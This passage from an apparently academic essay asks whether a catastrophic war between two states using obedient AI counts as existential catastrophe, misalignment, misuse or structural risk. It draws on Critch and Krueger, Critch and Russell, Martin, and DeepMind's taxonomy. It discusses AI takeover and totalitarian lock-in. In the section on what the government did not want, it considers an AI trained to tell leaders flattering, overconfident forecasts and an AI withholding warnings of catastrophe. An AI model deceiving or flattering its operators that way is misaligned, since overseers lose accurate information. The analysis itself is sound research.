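The weapons themselves could keep the survivors from rebuilding. In another of Martin's scenarios, "21st Century Visigoths", AI makes drones and bioweapons so cheap that small groups can obtain them. The weapons that helped destroy civilization then threaten every attempt to rebuild it. Martin has terrorists in mind, but a war between A and B could plausibly create the same danger if weapon designs spread during the fighting. Collapse might give the survivors some protection by destroying the laboratories and factories that the weapons require,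 but they would lose that protection as they recovered unless they had found a defense in the meantime.

How likely would failure have to be before the war counted? On the *ex ante* kind of definition that Greaves discusses, which goes by prospects, it is possible to work out a threshold. Let q be the chance that the survivors never recover, and f the share of humanity's original potential that a recovery would restore. If failing to recover leaves almost nothing, the expected share that remains is

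(1 − q)f.

The war destroys most of the expected potential when the expected share that remains, (1 − q) × f, is less than one half, where q is the chance that recovery fails and f is the share of potential that a recovery would restore. If recovery would be complete (f = 1), q has to exceed 0.5. If the war did some irreversible damage and recovery would restore only 60 percent, a much smaller chance of failure would be enough. With q = 0.2, for example, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

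Nobody knows these numbers for an actual war. But with billions of survivors, many of them far from the fighting, q seems unlikely to be near one half unless the cooling lasted much longer than expected or the weapons kept coming back. A war that killed 5 billion people would then fail the *ex ante* test, but it would still carry a risk of permanent collapse that no government should accept.

### Permanent rule by the winner

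The war could also do existential damage if one side won quickly. Suppose A's systems disable B's weapons and A wins with few losses. The outcome would be existential only if A then extended its control to the rest of the world, kept it indefinitely, and ruled badly enough to destroy most of humanity's potential. Otherwise, the result might still be terrible.

Martin's scenario "2084" follows this path. China gains a large lead in AI, becomes totalitarian, and conquers the world because its leaders expect the lead to be temporary. Martin finds this scenario hard to believe because wars of conquest are now rare and China would have to be confident that it could win a nuclear war. He suggests that this might take a military advantage equivalent to a hundred years or more of progress, which other countries would probably prevent by catching up. Fearon also doubts that superior AI would let a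 state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

But Martin also thinks totalitarian outcomes become more worrying if alignment succeeds and AI progress is very fast, because an aligned system could then easily take over on its operator's behalf. He considers that combination unlikely. The two-state case already assumes that alignment succeeds, so the danger depends largely on how quickly one side can pull ahead.

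Judging by history, keeping power forever would be harder than winning it. Dictators die, face foreign rivals, and depend on officials and soldiers who may turn on them. AI could weaken all of these limits. Martin mentions surveillance, tailored propaganda, automated production and life extension for the leaders. An automated army would need fewer willing soldiers, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Martin still expects some dissent to survive, and nobody can test whether a regime would last for millions of years.

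In the fear variant, victory would ease A's fear of B's AI only briefly, because B's scientists could rebuild their program or a third country could start one. Even if A had never wanted an empire, it might feel that it had to watch everyone, everywhere, to prevent either. Similarly, in Martin's "Freedom in Security", a Western alliance sets up a temporary surveillance state against terrorism and rogue AI, and it becomes permanent.

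### Martin's ratings

Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility, given a baseline world ten to twenty years from now, and for severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe. The scores below are for the scenarios closest to the two-state case and one in which a company takes power without a war between states.

| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
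| 60 Second War | The US and China fight over Taiwan with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict | A false alarm leads to nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
| 2084 | A totalitarian China conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Freedom in Security | A Western surveillance state becomes permanent | 3 | 4 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | A company uses aligned superintelligence to seize power | 3 | 4 |

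Martin surveys scenarios other than takeover by misaligned AI and concludes that war is the biggest threat among them. He cites war's high severity and clear routes to mass destruction, and adds that some of the AI technologies that could make war more likely are already foreseeable. He thinks the "Visigoths" scenario may be a comparable threat.

Martin describes the scores as "initial intuition and judgement" rather than the product of rigorous analysis, and he means them as a guide to what deserves more research. Multiplying them together to get a probability would be a mistake.

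The "60 Second War" gets a severity score of 9 largely because Martin specifies that it is far worse than a nuclear war, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone would build and use the weapons. The 7 for "Catalytic Conflict" is harder to accept. That war is fought with roughly today's nuclear arsenals, and Martin says that nuclear wars probably don't threaten extinction through nuclear winter. If a 7 means anything like a 70 percent chance of existential catastrophe, neither the nuclear-winter estimates nor his remarks about resilience support it.

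### If a human government wins

The main argument against counting the war as existential is that some humans may still be in charge afterward. If A's obedient AI defeats B, A's government still gives the orders. It can change its policies, and a later government can undo what it did. Its leaders probably want at least some people to live well. After an AI takeover, no human has that power. On this view, the war transfers power from some people to others, which may be monstrous, but humans still control the future. Martin gives this argument some support by explaining his score for "2084" partly on the grounds that "human life continues".

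The argument doesn't apply if A and B destroy each other, since either nobody is left to hold power or the survivors have too little to rebuild with. It may fail even when one side wins on the battlefield. Ross describes "self-assured destruction", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning that a successful nuclear attack could ruin the attacker's own climate. If the higher estimates of cooling are right, A could destroy B's arsenal and lose hardly any cities, but its people could still starve because of the cooling.

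New weapons create a similar problem when neither side can limit them. There is a human victor only if the winning side can stop the war, and a contagious pathogen would keep spreading after B surrendered. A's loyal AI might help A vaccinate its own people first, so there could still be a victor, but the vaccine would have to work against mutated forms of the pathogen and anything B had released in return. If commanders had also handed the fighting to systems too fast to recall, as in the "60 Second War", a government could still have the formal authority to end the war but no way to do so.

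A lasting tyranny is a harder case, because humans would still hold power. But those humans might be a dozen rulers who control everyone else's food, movements and children, and even so few people can destroy humanity's potential. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI with complete control of a population could easily kill it. The same is true of human rulers, so everyone else would survive only as long as the rulers wanted them to.

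The argument still has some merit, because human rulers seem more likely than a misaligned AI to care about some of the things that make life worth living. Martin gives "Authoritarian Pivotal Act" a severity of only 4 partly because whoever seized power would probably value human survival. This is a reason to expect many human victories to be less bad than an AI takeover, but it doesn't rule out an existential one. If A's government ruled the whole world for a century and its successors then gave up control, humanity's prospects could remain mostly intact. Whether a victory is existential therefore depends largely on whether a regime could use AI to make sure its successors never gave up control.

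## Whether such a war is a failure of alignment

Whether such a war is a failure of alignment depends partly on whether alignment is a property of each AI system or of all the systems taken together. In the two-state case, each system does what its own government wants. But hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so if the systems help to bring that about, they seem to have failed to do what people wanted.

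### A misaligned whole with obedient parts

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue for considering the systems together. They use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether the units or the people who built them cooperate or compete. A's and B's systems can therefore count as a single system, even while fighting each other.

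Critch and Krueger call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and people could not stop or reverse the transformation. The second condition has to hold even if everyone agreed that the transformation should stop. A prepotent system doesn't have to be smarter than people at everything. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and AI that consumed the Earth's resources fast enough could be prepotent in a similar way.

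Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system *misaligned* if deploying it would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. (They shorten "misaligned prepotent AI" to MPAI.) They define misalignment by a system's effects, not its goals or motives, because they want to avoid assuming that dangerous AI must be an agent with beliefs and desires.

They describe the relationship between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They distinguish four kinds of delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, and each kind has a counterpart in the two-state case.

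| Delegation | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One stakeholder | One system | A's government has one AI plan its defense |
| Single/multi | One stakeholder | Several systems | A's government uses separate AIs for intelligence, cyberattacks and drones |
| Multi/single | Several stakeholders | One system | A and an ally share an early-warning AI |
| Multi/multi | Several stakeholders | Several systems | A and B each use their own AIs, which fight each other |

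Critch and Krueger observe that most technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had dealt with single/single delegation, in which one stakeholder delegates to one AI system. An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is united and organized enough for an AI to treat it like one person. Critch and Krueger expect success with single/single delegation to lead quickly to multi/multi delegation, with several stakeholders and several systems, because others will copy a powerful system or demand a share in controlling it. Interactions between the systems can then cause new problems. Their example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing traders' algorithms contributed to a dramatic market crash that presumably none of the traders had asked for.

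Critch and Krueger apply the same reasoning to a war between AI systems that makes the environment unsurvivable for humanity. They say that if warring teams developed the systems, the aggregate system formed by the interaction is an MPAI. They classify this as *uncoordinated development*, in which no single team is responsible for the dangerous technology. In another of their examples, one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and a second group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The system learns the algorithm and becomes prepotent, though neither group built a prepotent system alone. Likewise, A's systems might be unable to destroy humanity's future unless B's systems fought back.

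The classification changes with what the developers knew and intended. If one team recognized that its involvement would make the war unsurvivable, Critch and Krueger say the case could be voluntary deployment. If the developers didn't expect or intend the war, or its intensity, it could be unrecognized prepotence, unrecognized misalignment or involuntary deployment. They also consider an unexpected coalition of AI systems, which could take power from humanity without any fighting. If everyone expected the coalition but human institutions failed to cooperate to stop it, they would classify it as uncoordinated development or involuntary deployment.

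These labels don't quite fit the rest of Critch and Krueger's scheme. Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger reserve every category except uncoordinated development for cases where a single team built the MPAI, but a war between A and B involves at least two teams. The labels also depend on what developers knew or intended, whereas in the two-state case governments decide whether to fight. A company that built A's systems might see the danger and have no say in that decision. The passage is therefore more useful as a sketch than as a finished classification, but Critch and Krueger treat the aggregate as misaligned under every label.

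Another of their cases shows that this kind of misalignment has little to do with motives. After people deploy a technology, a human conflict might destroy resources or coordination that they need to survive the technology's effects. If the technology doesn't adjust, it becomes an MPAI, even though nothing inside it has changed. For example, A's automated factories might release a poison that a functioning society can filter out of its water. If the war destroyed the filters and the factories kept running, Critch and Krueger would call the factories misaligned once humanity could no longer survive the poison.

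### Nobody gave the whole its orders

On Christiano's definition, each side's systems are aligned with their own government. But the aggregate of both sides' systems has no operator and isn't trying to do anything, so it is hard to see how it could be either aligned or misaligned in this sense.

Carlsmith's argument, and therefore his probability estimate, also leaves out the war, although the argument doesn't depend on a single rogue AI. He puts less emphasis than some writers on one actor coming to dominate the world, and his fifth premise is that some power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Many systems with different owners could contribute to that disempowerment, but all of them would need faulty objectives, which A's and B's systems don't have.

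B might find the difference hard to see. Carlsmith worries about capable, nonhuman agents that actively work to gain power over people who want to stop them. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. A's systems would be trying to defeat B, and they might be very good at it. But they would be doing so because A's government wanted them to, so making them follow A's intentions more faithfully wouldn't help B.

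Carlsmith's argument only weakly supports the view that such a war isn't a failure of alignment. He says he focuses on power-seeking "as opposed to 'misalignment' more broadly", so there may be kinds of misalignment that his argument doesn't cover.

The disagreement between Christiano's definition and Critch and Krueger's is partly about words. Critch and Krueger first describe AI alignment in general as getting a system to behave in accordance with the values of another entity, which could be a person, an institution or all of humanity. A's systems could meet this standard if the institution is A's government. Critch and Krueger then choose human survival as the threshold for misalignment in their own report, but they suggest that people working in other contexts might prefer a different threshold and call MPAI "unsurvivable AI". If they had used that term throughout, their claim would be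 that A's and B's systems together make the world unsurvivable, which anyone who thinks the systems' fighting has that effect already accepts.

They also admit that it is somewhat unclear what "alignment" should mean for a set of AI systems. It could mean that each system is aligned with its own stakeholders, or that the whole set is aligned.

There is still a reason to keep their use of the word. People disagree about what an AI aligned with all of humanity would do, but almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if humans could no longer survive. Critch and Krueger suggest that misalignment may therefore be easier to agree on than alignment when many people have a stake. A and B can want opposite things and still share the minimal standard that humans must be able to survive. Testing each system against its own government's wishes could miss that the systems together violate that standard.

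However, the standard covers only survival. Critch and Krueger deliberately leave out futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or ends up in a permanently flawed condition. If A won the war and imposed a permanent tyranny, the result could be an existential catastrophe without the aggregate being misaligned in their sense. A standard that everyone shared would also be harder to find, since the tyrants might be happy with the outcome.

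### Whether any nuclear war would count

The aggregate argument seems too broad. In a nuclear war without AI, each missile goes where its owner sends it, but together the missiles may cause an outcome that no owner wanted. If AI systems that each follow their owners' orders can form a misaligned whole, perhaps missiles can too. Any sufficiently terrible war would then count as misalignment, and we would learn little about AI from calling it that.

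Critch and Krueger don't discuss this objection, but their definitions suggest a reply. They define an AI system as made up of automated decision-making units, and a missile flying to a target that an officer chose isn't making the relevant decisions. They also treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons separately, as hazardous technologies that people developed without AI. Their research proposals don't explicitly cover the danger from new weapons of this sort, even if AI helps to develop them. This omission fits the distinction between weapons and the systems that decide how to use them, though it doesn't show that the danger has nothing to do with alignment.

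On this reply, a war could produce an MPAI if AI systems select the targets and decide when to launch, but not if officers fire weapons that AI designed. AI that only advises a president is harder to classify. Critch and Krueger count decision-making tools as AI systems, but they leave open what it means for a system to "bring about" unsurvivable conditions. Their example of the problem is a system that builds a second system, which then does the damage. It is at least as hard to say whether an AI adviser brings about a war that a president orders.

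Critch and Krueger's definitions narrow the class of wars in two other ways. The war has to leave humanity unable to survive, which existing nuclear arsenals probably couldn't do, and people have to lose the ability to prevent extinction. If A and B could have saved humanity at any moment by agreeing to a ceasefire but never did, the systems would fall under a separate term, *extinctive* AI, which covers extinction that humanity could have prevented at every point. Martin's "60 Second War" is different because nobody can recall the forces once it starts. Critch and Krueger allow for systems that become misaligned after deployment, so in a war like Martin's, the aggregate could become an MPAI once a ceasefire would no longer save anyone.

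This answers the objection that every nuclear war would count, but the boundary can still look arbitrary. Two wars could have the same orders and the same launches at the same times, with officers carrying out the orders in one and software in the other. Only the war with software could involve an MPAI, even though the software did only what an obedient officer would have done. If "misalignment" is supposed to explain what went wrong, it is odd that it applies to only one of the wars.

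The boundary makes more sense as a guide for people who build AI. Critch and Krueger organize their categories around developers, and they propose research that might help developers notice when their systems are becoming violent toward each other and recall those systems. They also imagine "peacekeeping" AI systems that could detect a conflict and enforce peace. Engineers have good reason to ask what a whole collection of systems will do, but if the collection would destroy humanity, it doesn't follow that any of the systems had the wrong aims.

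### When the government did not want the result

Another argument that the war must involve misalignment is that no government intends its own ruin. If A's president wanted to win a war and his AI helped him destroy his own country, perhaps it didn't do what he wanted. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on what the AI knew and what it told him.

**The AI misjudges the danger.** Suppose the AI tells the president that a strike has a 95 percent chance of disarming B, but similar forecasts have come true only 65 percent of the time. (Critch and Krueger use nearly the same numbers in an example about someone selling investments.) If the AI sincerely believes its forecast, it has made an honest mistake, which is compatible with intent alignment.

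The cause of the overconfidence could change this verdict. If A's developers rewarded the AI for forecasts that officials found convincing, it might have learned to tell leaders what they like to hear. Critch and Krueger warn that if developers optimize an AI's explanations merely to convince people, they are essentially training it to deceive them when it is wrong. An AI that tried to please the president when he wanted an honest forecast would be misaligned with him. Such misalignment could be very hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, and after a ruinous war there might be nobody left to investigate.

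**The AI sees the danger and does not warn.** Critch and Krueger describe a doctor, Alice, who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a severe allergy to it. Her intern, Bob, knows about the allergy. It is more sensible for Bob to suspect that Alice doesn't know, and to ask her, than to infer that she wants to harm the patient or that the patient is no longer allergic. Similarly, an AI that foresees catastrophe should suspect that the president hasn't understood the danger, and warn him.

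An AI's silence about the risk of catastrophe is usually a failure of alignment, then, and it can be one even if the AI has no secret plan. The AI might follow the order to prepare a strike and treat everything else as irrelevant. Critch and Krueger compare learning someone's preferences to being an employee whose boss asks for higher profits but also hopes, without saying so, that he won't hack a competitor's bank account. Similarly, a president who asks for a war plan presumably wants to hear that it could end civilization, even if he doesn't ask about the risk.

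There are exceptions. The AI might wrongly believe that the president already knows, which would be another honest mistake. Or the president, fully aware of what he could miss, might have told it to stop warning him. But if the AI stays silent because it wants the war, or because it doesn't care what the president would want to know, it is misaligned with him. A war that happened for this reason would fall outside the two-state case, which assumes that every AI is loyal.

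**The AI warns and then obeys.** Suppose the AI tells the president that the strike has a 5 percent chance of ending civilization. He understands this, thinks that B will otherwise subjugate A, and orders the strike anyway. The AI carries it out, and civilization ends. The president didn't want this outcome, but he did want to launch the strike despite the risk. The AI did what he wanted, so it was aligned with him.

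Critch and Krueger's discussion of deference helps explain why an AI might obey an order that it thinks is wrong. A doctor is confident that her patient should take an anesthetic, but the law requires his consent and she expects him to refuse. She has to respect his decision rather than slip the drug in with his other medicine. An AI that overrode its operator whenever it was confident would be hard to control, even if it was often right.

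The comparison is limited because the patient mostly risks his own health, while the president risks everyone's future. Critch and Krueger recognize that too much deference can be dangerous. Many people could suffer or die if an AI running a city's electrical grid let one person shut the grid down. Critch and Krueger think larger failures of this sort might someday present existential risks. This is a good reason to build AI that refuses some orders, but it doesn't show that an AI that obeyed was misaligned with the person who gave the order.

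If the president gave the order in a panic and would have changed his mind after an hour's sleep, an AI that obeyed him arguably failed to serve his considered wishes. An AI that knew he would change his mind and had time to wait should at least have said so. But this argument doesn't apply to a president who has thought carefully and still prefers the gamble. There is no reason to assume that every leader who takes a terrible risk is confused about what he wants.

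Of these cases, only the one where the AI hides what it knows is usually a failure of intent alignment. Under Critch and Krueger's test, if AI systems fight the war and make the world unsurvivable, they are misaligned in aggregate whether the president's AI was mistaken, silent or completely honest. Intent alignment is therefore the better concept for working out whether an AI failed its government. Whether leaders would listen to an honest warning is a separate question.

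### Leaders who do not serve their citizens

The previous examples treat what the president wants as what A wants. But suppose he would lose his office and probably go to prison if he accepted B's terms. His citizens would much rather accept the terms than take a 5 percent chance of ruin. He orders the strike to save himself. His AI warns him and then obeys.

The AI is aligned with the president, but he may not be the only operator who matters. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single stakeholder only if it is united enough, and they leave open how to decide when it is. A's government isn't united in the relevant sense, because the person giving orders in its name is working against the country it is supposed to serve.

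Whether the war is a failure of alignment therefore depends on what A's designers meant the AI to do. If they meant it to obey whoever is president, it worked as intended, and the failure is in A's political system. A president with obedient generals could have caused the same problem. If they meant it to serve the country and to obey the president only when he acts on the country's behalf, it went against their intentions by helping him, so it is misaligned with them even though it is aligned with him.

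Critch and Krueger's research on "social contract learning" is relevant to the second kind of design. In their example, Alice offers to have her company buy goods from Bob's company at an exorbitant price. Bob's company would profit, but he might refuse because he thinks Alice should deal honestly on her employer's behalf. Critch and Krueger would like AI to learn to respect the implicit terms of arrangements among many people and institutions. An AI that had learned this might refuse to help a president who was betraying his country, but A would then need a way to stop it from refusing legitimate orders.

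Serving the citizens is still different from serving humanity. A's citizens might agree with the president that a small chance of ruin is better than life under B. An AI perfectly aligned with them would then carry out the same strike. Its own aims would give it a reason to refuse only if it also cared about others, such as the people of B or the generations who would never be born.

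## Whether it is misuse or structural risk

If every AI in the war served its own government faithfully, the main categories left are misuse and structural risk. Writers on AI risk define both in several ways, and the same war can fall into either category depending on who built the AI, what its owner feared, and which harm one is trying to explain.

### Misuse as any human decision

Martin defines misuse most broadly. He counts a catastrophe as misuse if human decisions are its main cause, in contrast to accidents such as a takeover by misaligned AI. His first example is an extinction-level war that people wage with one or more aligned AIs, although the survey he builds on listed war and misuse separately. Both variants of the two-state case are misuse by this definition, because in each a government decides to attack, whatever its reasons.

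The misuse category covers almost every existential catastrophe from AI except a takeover. In Martin's "Catalytic Conflict", Russia's AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and triggers a false alarm, and NATO launches a preemptive strike. Many people would call that an accident. Martin can call it misuse because NATO chose to strike, but almost every disaster involves human choices. He also discusses structural risks, such as social decay, under misuse and says they come largely from collective dynamics. So if Martin calls a war misuse, someone else can call it structural without contradicting him.

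*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. This argument fits the conquest variant well, since A can only use AI for conquest if the AI does what A wants. It fits the fear variant less well, because A fears B's AI and might fear it even more if nobody controlled it.

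### Misuse by the developer's standard

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a narrower definition and divides AI risk into four areas. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally gets an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the AI itself knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. Mistakes occur when the AI doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems.

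On this definition, whether the conquest variant is misuse depends on who supplied A's AI, even if the orders, weapons and deaths are the same. A's attack is misuse if a private company built the AI and forbade its use in wars of aggression, but not if A's defense ministry built it to fight such wars, because the developer then has no objection.

This makes some sense as advice to a company, though it would be absurd as a moral judgment about the war. Shah and colleagues say they chose the four areas to group risks that call for similar countermeasures. A developer can counter misuse by securing its models against theft, restricting access, and monitoring what users do. A company could try all of these against A's government, but a ministry that built its own AI for conquest would not use them against itself.

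Shah and colleagues also say that their risk areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. A conquest with ministry-built AI may fall outside all of them. It doesn't seem to be misuse, because the developer approved of it, or misalignment, because the AI obeyed, or structural risk, because one person could have prevented it by not giving the order.

If A attacked because its war-planning AI underestimated B's ability to retaliate, the disaster might count as a mistake. Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is relatively unlikely, but they name military applications as one of two settings where it is most plausible, because competition could push states to deploy AI despite the danger. They limit mistakes to fairly short sequences of outputs, so that the surrounding situation stays roughly constant. Under that limit, one bad forecast on the eve of an attack could qualify, though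 several years of bad strategic advice probably wouldn't.

### War as a type of its own

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives war a separate category. It sorts harms to whole societies with a decision tree about the people who created the AI. Sorting a harm takes up to five questions, and the first "no" determines its type.

| Question about the AI's creators | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
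| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did it expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did it expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did it intend the AI to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
| Was it acting mainly for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

Five yes answers lead to "state weaponization", a label that covers both aggressors and defenders. In the conquest variant, A's AI easily qualifies if A's government built it for war. An AI that B built to fight off invaders also qualifies, because B meant it to harm someone too.

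In the fear variant, the answer depends on what A built its AI for. Suppose A built its systems for scientific research and B feared what they might lead to. A didn't intend to harm anyone. If A knew how B would react and went ahead anyway, this counts as willful indifference, and if A had no idea, it counts as "worse than expected".

The first question is harder to answer, because two rival governments built the AI in this war. Taken together, their systems have no unified creator, so the type would be diffusion of responsibility. This seems right for the fear variant but wrong for the conquest variant, where A is clearly responsible for the war even if B built half of the AI. But Critch and Russell ask who created the technology, and they don't say how to apply this question when two hostile groups did.

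They do notice a related problem in an earlier taxonomy by Yampolskiy, which assumed that an AI's creators share one intention. Several systems with different objectives may have no single "creator's intent". The same objection applies to Shah and colleagues' definition when each side in a war has its own developer.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA* does not consider how many humans take part in causing a catastrophe. This may be an advantage in the two-state case, because the type would be the same whether officers or software fired the weapons, as long as the creators' intentions were the same.

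Critch and Russell's remedies for "state weaponization" are mostly ways to help states reach agreements, although the term sounds like misuse. They suggest technical methods for sharing control of powerful systems and AI mediators that propose compromises. As a first research project, they describe a game in which Alice knows the goal, Bob holds the controller, and an AI called Medi drafts messages from one to the other. A later version would give Bob a goal of his own and let Medi propose contracts to both players.

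Medi might, however, close a deal that looks good to Bob only because he has misjudged it, and if Medi holds back such deals, Bob may walk away. Critch and Russell say this conflict disappears only if Alice and Bob come to believe the same things. Mediation might therefore help when A and B disagree about who would win a war. It would help less with Fearon's commitment problem, since B could understand the deal and still break it later. Shared control of the AI might make that harder. Critch and Russell admit that the idea may be unlikely to work.

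### Self-defense

Suppose state A invades state B, and B uses its AI to fight back. The war escalates and humanity loses its future. Several definitions imply that B misused its AI by defending itself, which would be a strange thing to say.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes misuse risks as coming from deliberately using AI in a harmful way. B's defense qualifies, even though B has no malice, because B deliberately uses AI to kill A's soldiers. Shah and colleagues compare their definition to one that Miles Brundage and others published in 2018, which counts deploying AI to undermine another party's security as malicious use. B's counterattack deliberately undermines A's security. If B bought its AI from a company that prohibits all military use, B's defense is misuse on Shah and colleagues' definition, however a court would judge the invasion.

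Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as *unethical* use, and say the clearest cases involve malicious motives. Their definition seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by the word. If B's defense is justified, only A's invasion is misuse under this definition.

International law generally allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, but a war that is lawful at the start can still involve terrible choices later. B might release a pathogen that it knows will spread to neutral countries, or keep firing at cities after its own scientists warn that the smoke will cause a worldwide famine. Most people would call either choice unethical even though A started the war. It is therefore better to ask whether a particular use of AI was misuse than whether B's whole war was.

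In the fear variant, both governments could claim self-defense, but the claim is much weaker than B's because nobody has attacked yet. A court might find that whichever state struck first broke the law, even if it sincerely believed the other was about to strike. The first strike would then be misuse by a legal standard, but probably not by one that requires malice. Whether it was misuse by the ethical standard depends largely on how reasonable the fear was and whether the government had tried anything else.

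### Neither accident nor misuse

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023), who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch, objects to dividing AI risks into only accidents and misuse, because neither word describes how a catastrophe would probably happen. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen it coming, but he expects people to take obvious risks that they should have taken more seriously. "Misuse" suggests someone who wanted to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but many people would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

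This describes the conquest variant rather well. A's government risks everyone's future to dominate B, though it doesn't want a ruined world.

In the comments on Krueger's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example almost identical to the two-state case. The generals of one country want their AGI to help them win a war, even if it kills enemy civilians and bystanders, and the generals of another country want the same from theirs. Between them, the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes doesn't count this as an accident, because the systems did what their designers intended, or as misuse, because he doesn't necessarily want to call either side bad actors.

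Krueger replies that it would be odd to say the designers intended everyone to die. He suggests thinking of intentions as "incomplete specifications". The generals asked for victory but didn't specify most of what they would have cared about had they seen the result.

Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, defends the dichotomy. He would sort disasters by whether the developers intended them. The war looks like an accident on that test, since nobody who built the AI intended human extinction. Martin would call the same war misuse because people decided to fight it. They agree about what happened but differ on whether to classify the war by its final result or by the decisions that led to it.

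### Changing one government

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective because they thought that the categories of accident and misuse draw attention only to the last step before a harm. People using these categories look for an engineer who should have been more careful or a malicious user to stop, and assume that one agent could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than to ask who set it off.

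They illustrate this with the railways of 1914. If the timetables put every government under pressure to mobilize at once, a more patient minister in one capital would still have faced rivals who felt unable to wait. The example is weaker if German leaders were unusually willing to risk war, because a different government in Berlin might then have made a large difference even with the same timetables.

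The conquest variant fails the test, because there would have been no invasion and no war if a peaceful government had been in power in A. This result doesn't depend on blaming A. The test is only about whether one agent could have changed the outcome, not whether it should have, and an immediate surrender by B might also have saved humanity.

In the fear variant, suppose a new government in A would never strike first. B can't be sure of this, and even if it were, it might worry about what A's next government will do with the same AI. B still has a reason to attack, so the risk remains.

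How much of the risk of war remains when one government shows restraint depends on how the two governments' fears are related. Suppose governments A and B each have a 20 percent chance of being frightened enough to attack. If these chances are independent, the probability of war is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. A perfectly peaceful A would reduce it to 20 percent, so the risk would not be "basically" unchanged, to use Zwetsloot and Dafoe's word. But if the same crises frighten both governments, so that B would attack whenever A would, the probability is 20 percent whether or not A shows restraint. The fear variant is closer to the second case, because both sides fear the same technology and each side's fear increases the other's.

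The number of states also matters. If ten states each have an independent 5 percent chance of attacking, the probability of war is about 40 percent, and pacifying one state only reduces it to 37 percent. Similarly, removing one hiker from a crowded avalanche slope does little to reduce the risk of an avalanche. A rivalry between two states is about the smallest possible structure, so changing one state can make a real difference, especially if the other notices and calms down. The fear variant is most clearly structural when neither government can prove its peaceful intentions.

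Zwetsloot and Dafoe also consider how existing rivalries affect the way people use AI. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. If A and B both follow this policy, they can both end up with such weapons even if neither wants them, because it is enough for one to believe that the other has started.

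Their other example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look worse than its competitors. They also worried that the new chief executive would cut their unit. The pressure on the engineers contributed a good deal to what looked like a technical accident. Likewise, a war of conquest could look like pure ambition even if A started it partly because it expected to lose its lead within a year.

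### Blame

Calling the war structural could make it sound as if nobody did anything wrong. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, had raised this objection two years earlier in a comment on Krueger's post. He argued that people blame someone for an accident when a product fails, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To him, "structural" suggested much more strongly than "accident" that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought structural risk was often the better description. He worried that blaming developers would lead people to think that more careful developers were the whole solution, when competition would keep pushing developers to be less careful.

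The 2025 paper uses the word as Shah had described. Its overview of the four areas describes structural risks as harms from dynamics in which "no single agent is at fault". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test doesn't require this. If B would have attacked anyway, A couldn't have prevented the war by holding back, but A's president may still have done something terrible by attacking first. The risk could therefore be structural even if both governments were at fault.

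A scale from criminal law may be more useful for judging the leaders. It runs from intended harm, through harm as a known side effect ("oblique intent"), a known chance of harm (recklessness) and a chance one should have known about (negligence), to an accident nobody could have expected. A commenter on the post about structural risk that Whittlestone co-wrote recommends the scale for sorting cases.

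No government in the two-state case intends to destroy humanity's future. The president who ordered a strike after his AI warned that it had a 5 percent chance of ending civilization was reckless. If he had never asked what the smoke from burning cities would do, he might have been negligent instead. If his AI had made an honest and understandable mistake about the danger, the catastrophe might have been close to an accident, even though the attack was deliberate.

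On this scale, a conqueror and a frightened president who accept the same 5 percent chance are equally reckless. Most people would judge the president less harshly, because he took the risk to avoid something he thought was nearly as bad. The scale measures what leaders knew, while the two variants differ in what leaders wanted, and we need to consider both knowledge and motive to say how much blame a leader deserves.

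### Structure as a perspective

Whittlestone and her co-author describe structure as first of all a way of looking at any risk, by asking how incentives push even competent and well-meaning people toward harmful actions. They think it is a mistake to treat structural risk as a category that excludes the others. They count the Uber crash, for example, as partly an accident and partly a result of incentives. Similarly, misuse would have a structural cause if researchers released a model because their field rewards publication and someone else then used it to spread misinformation.

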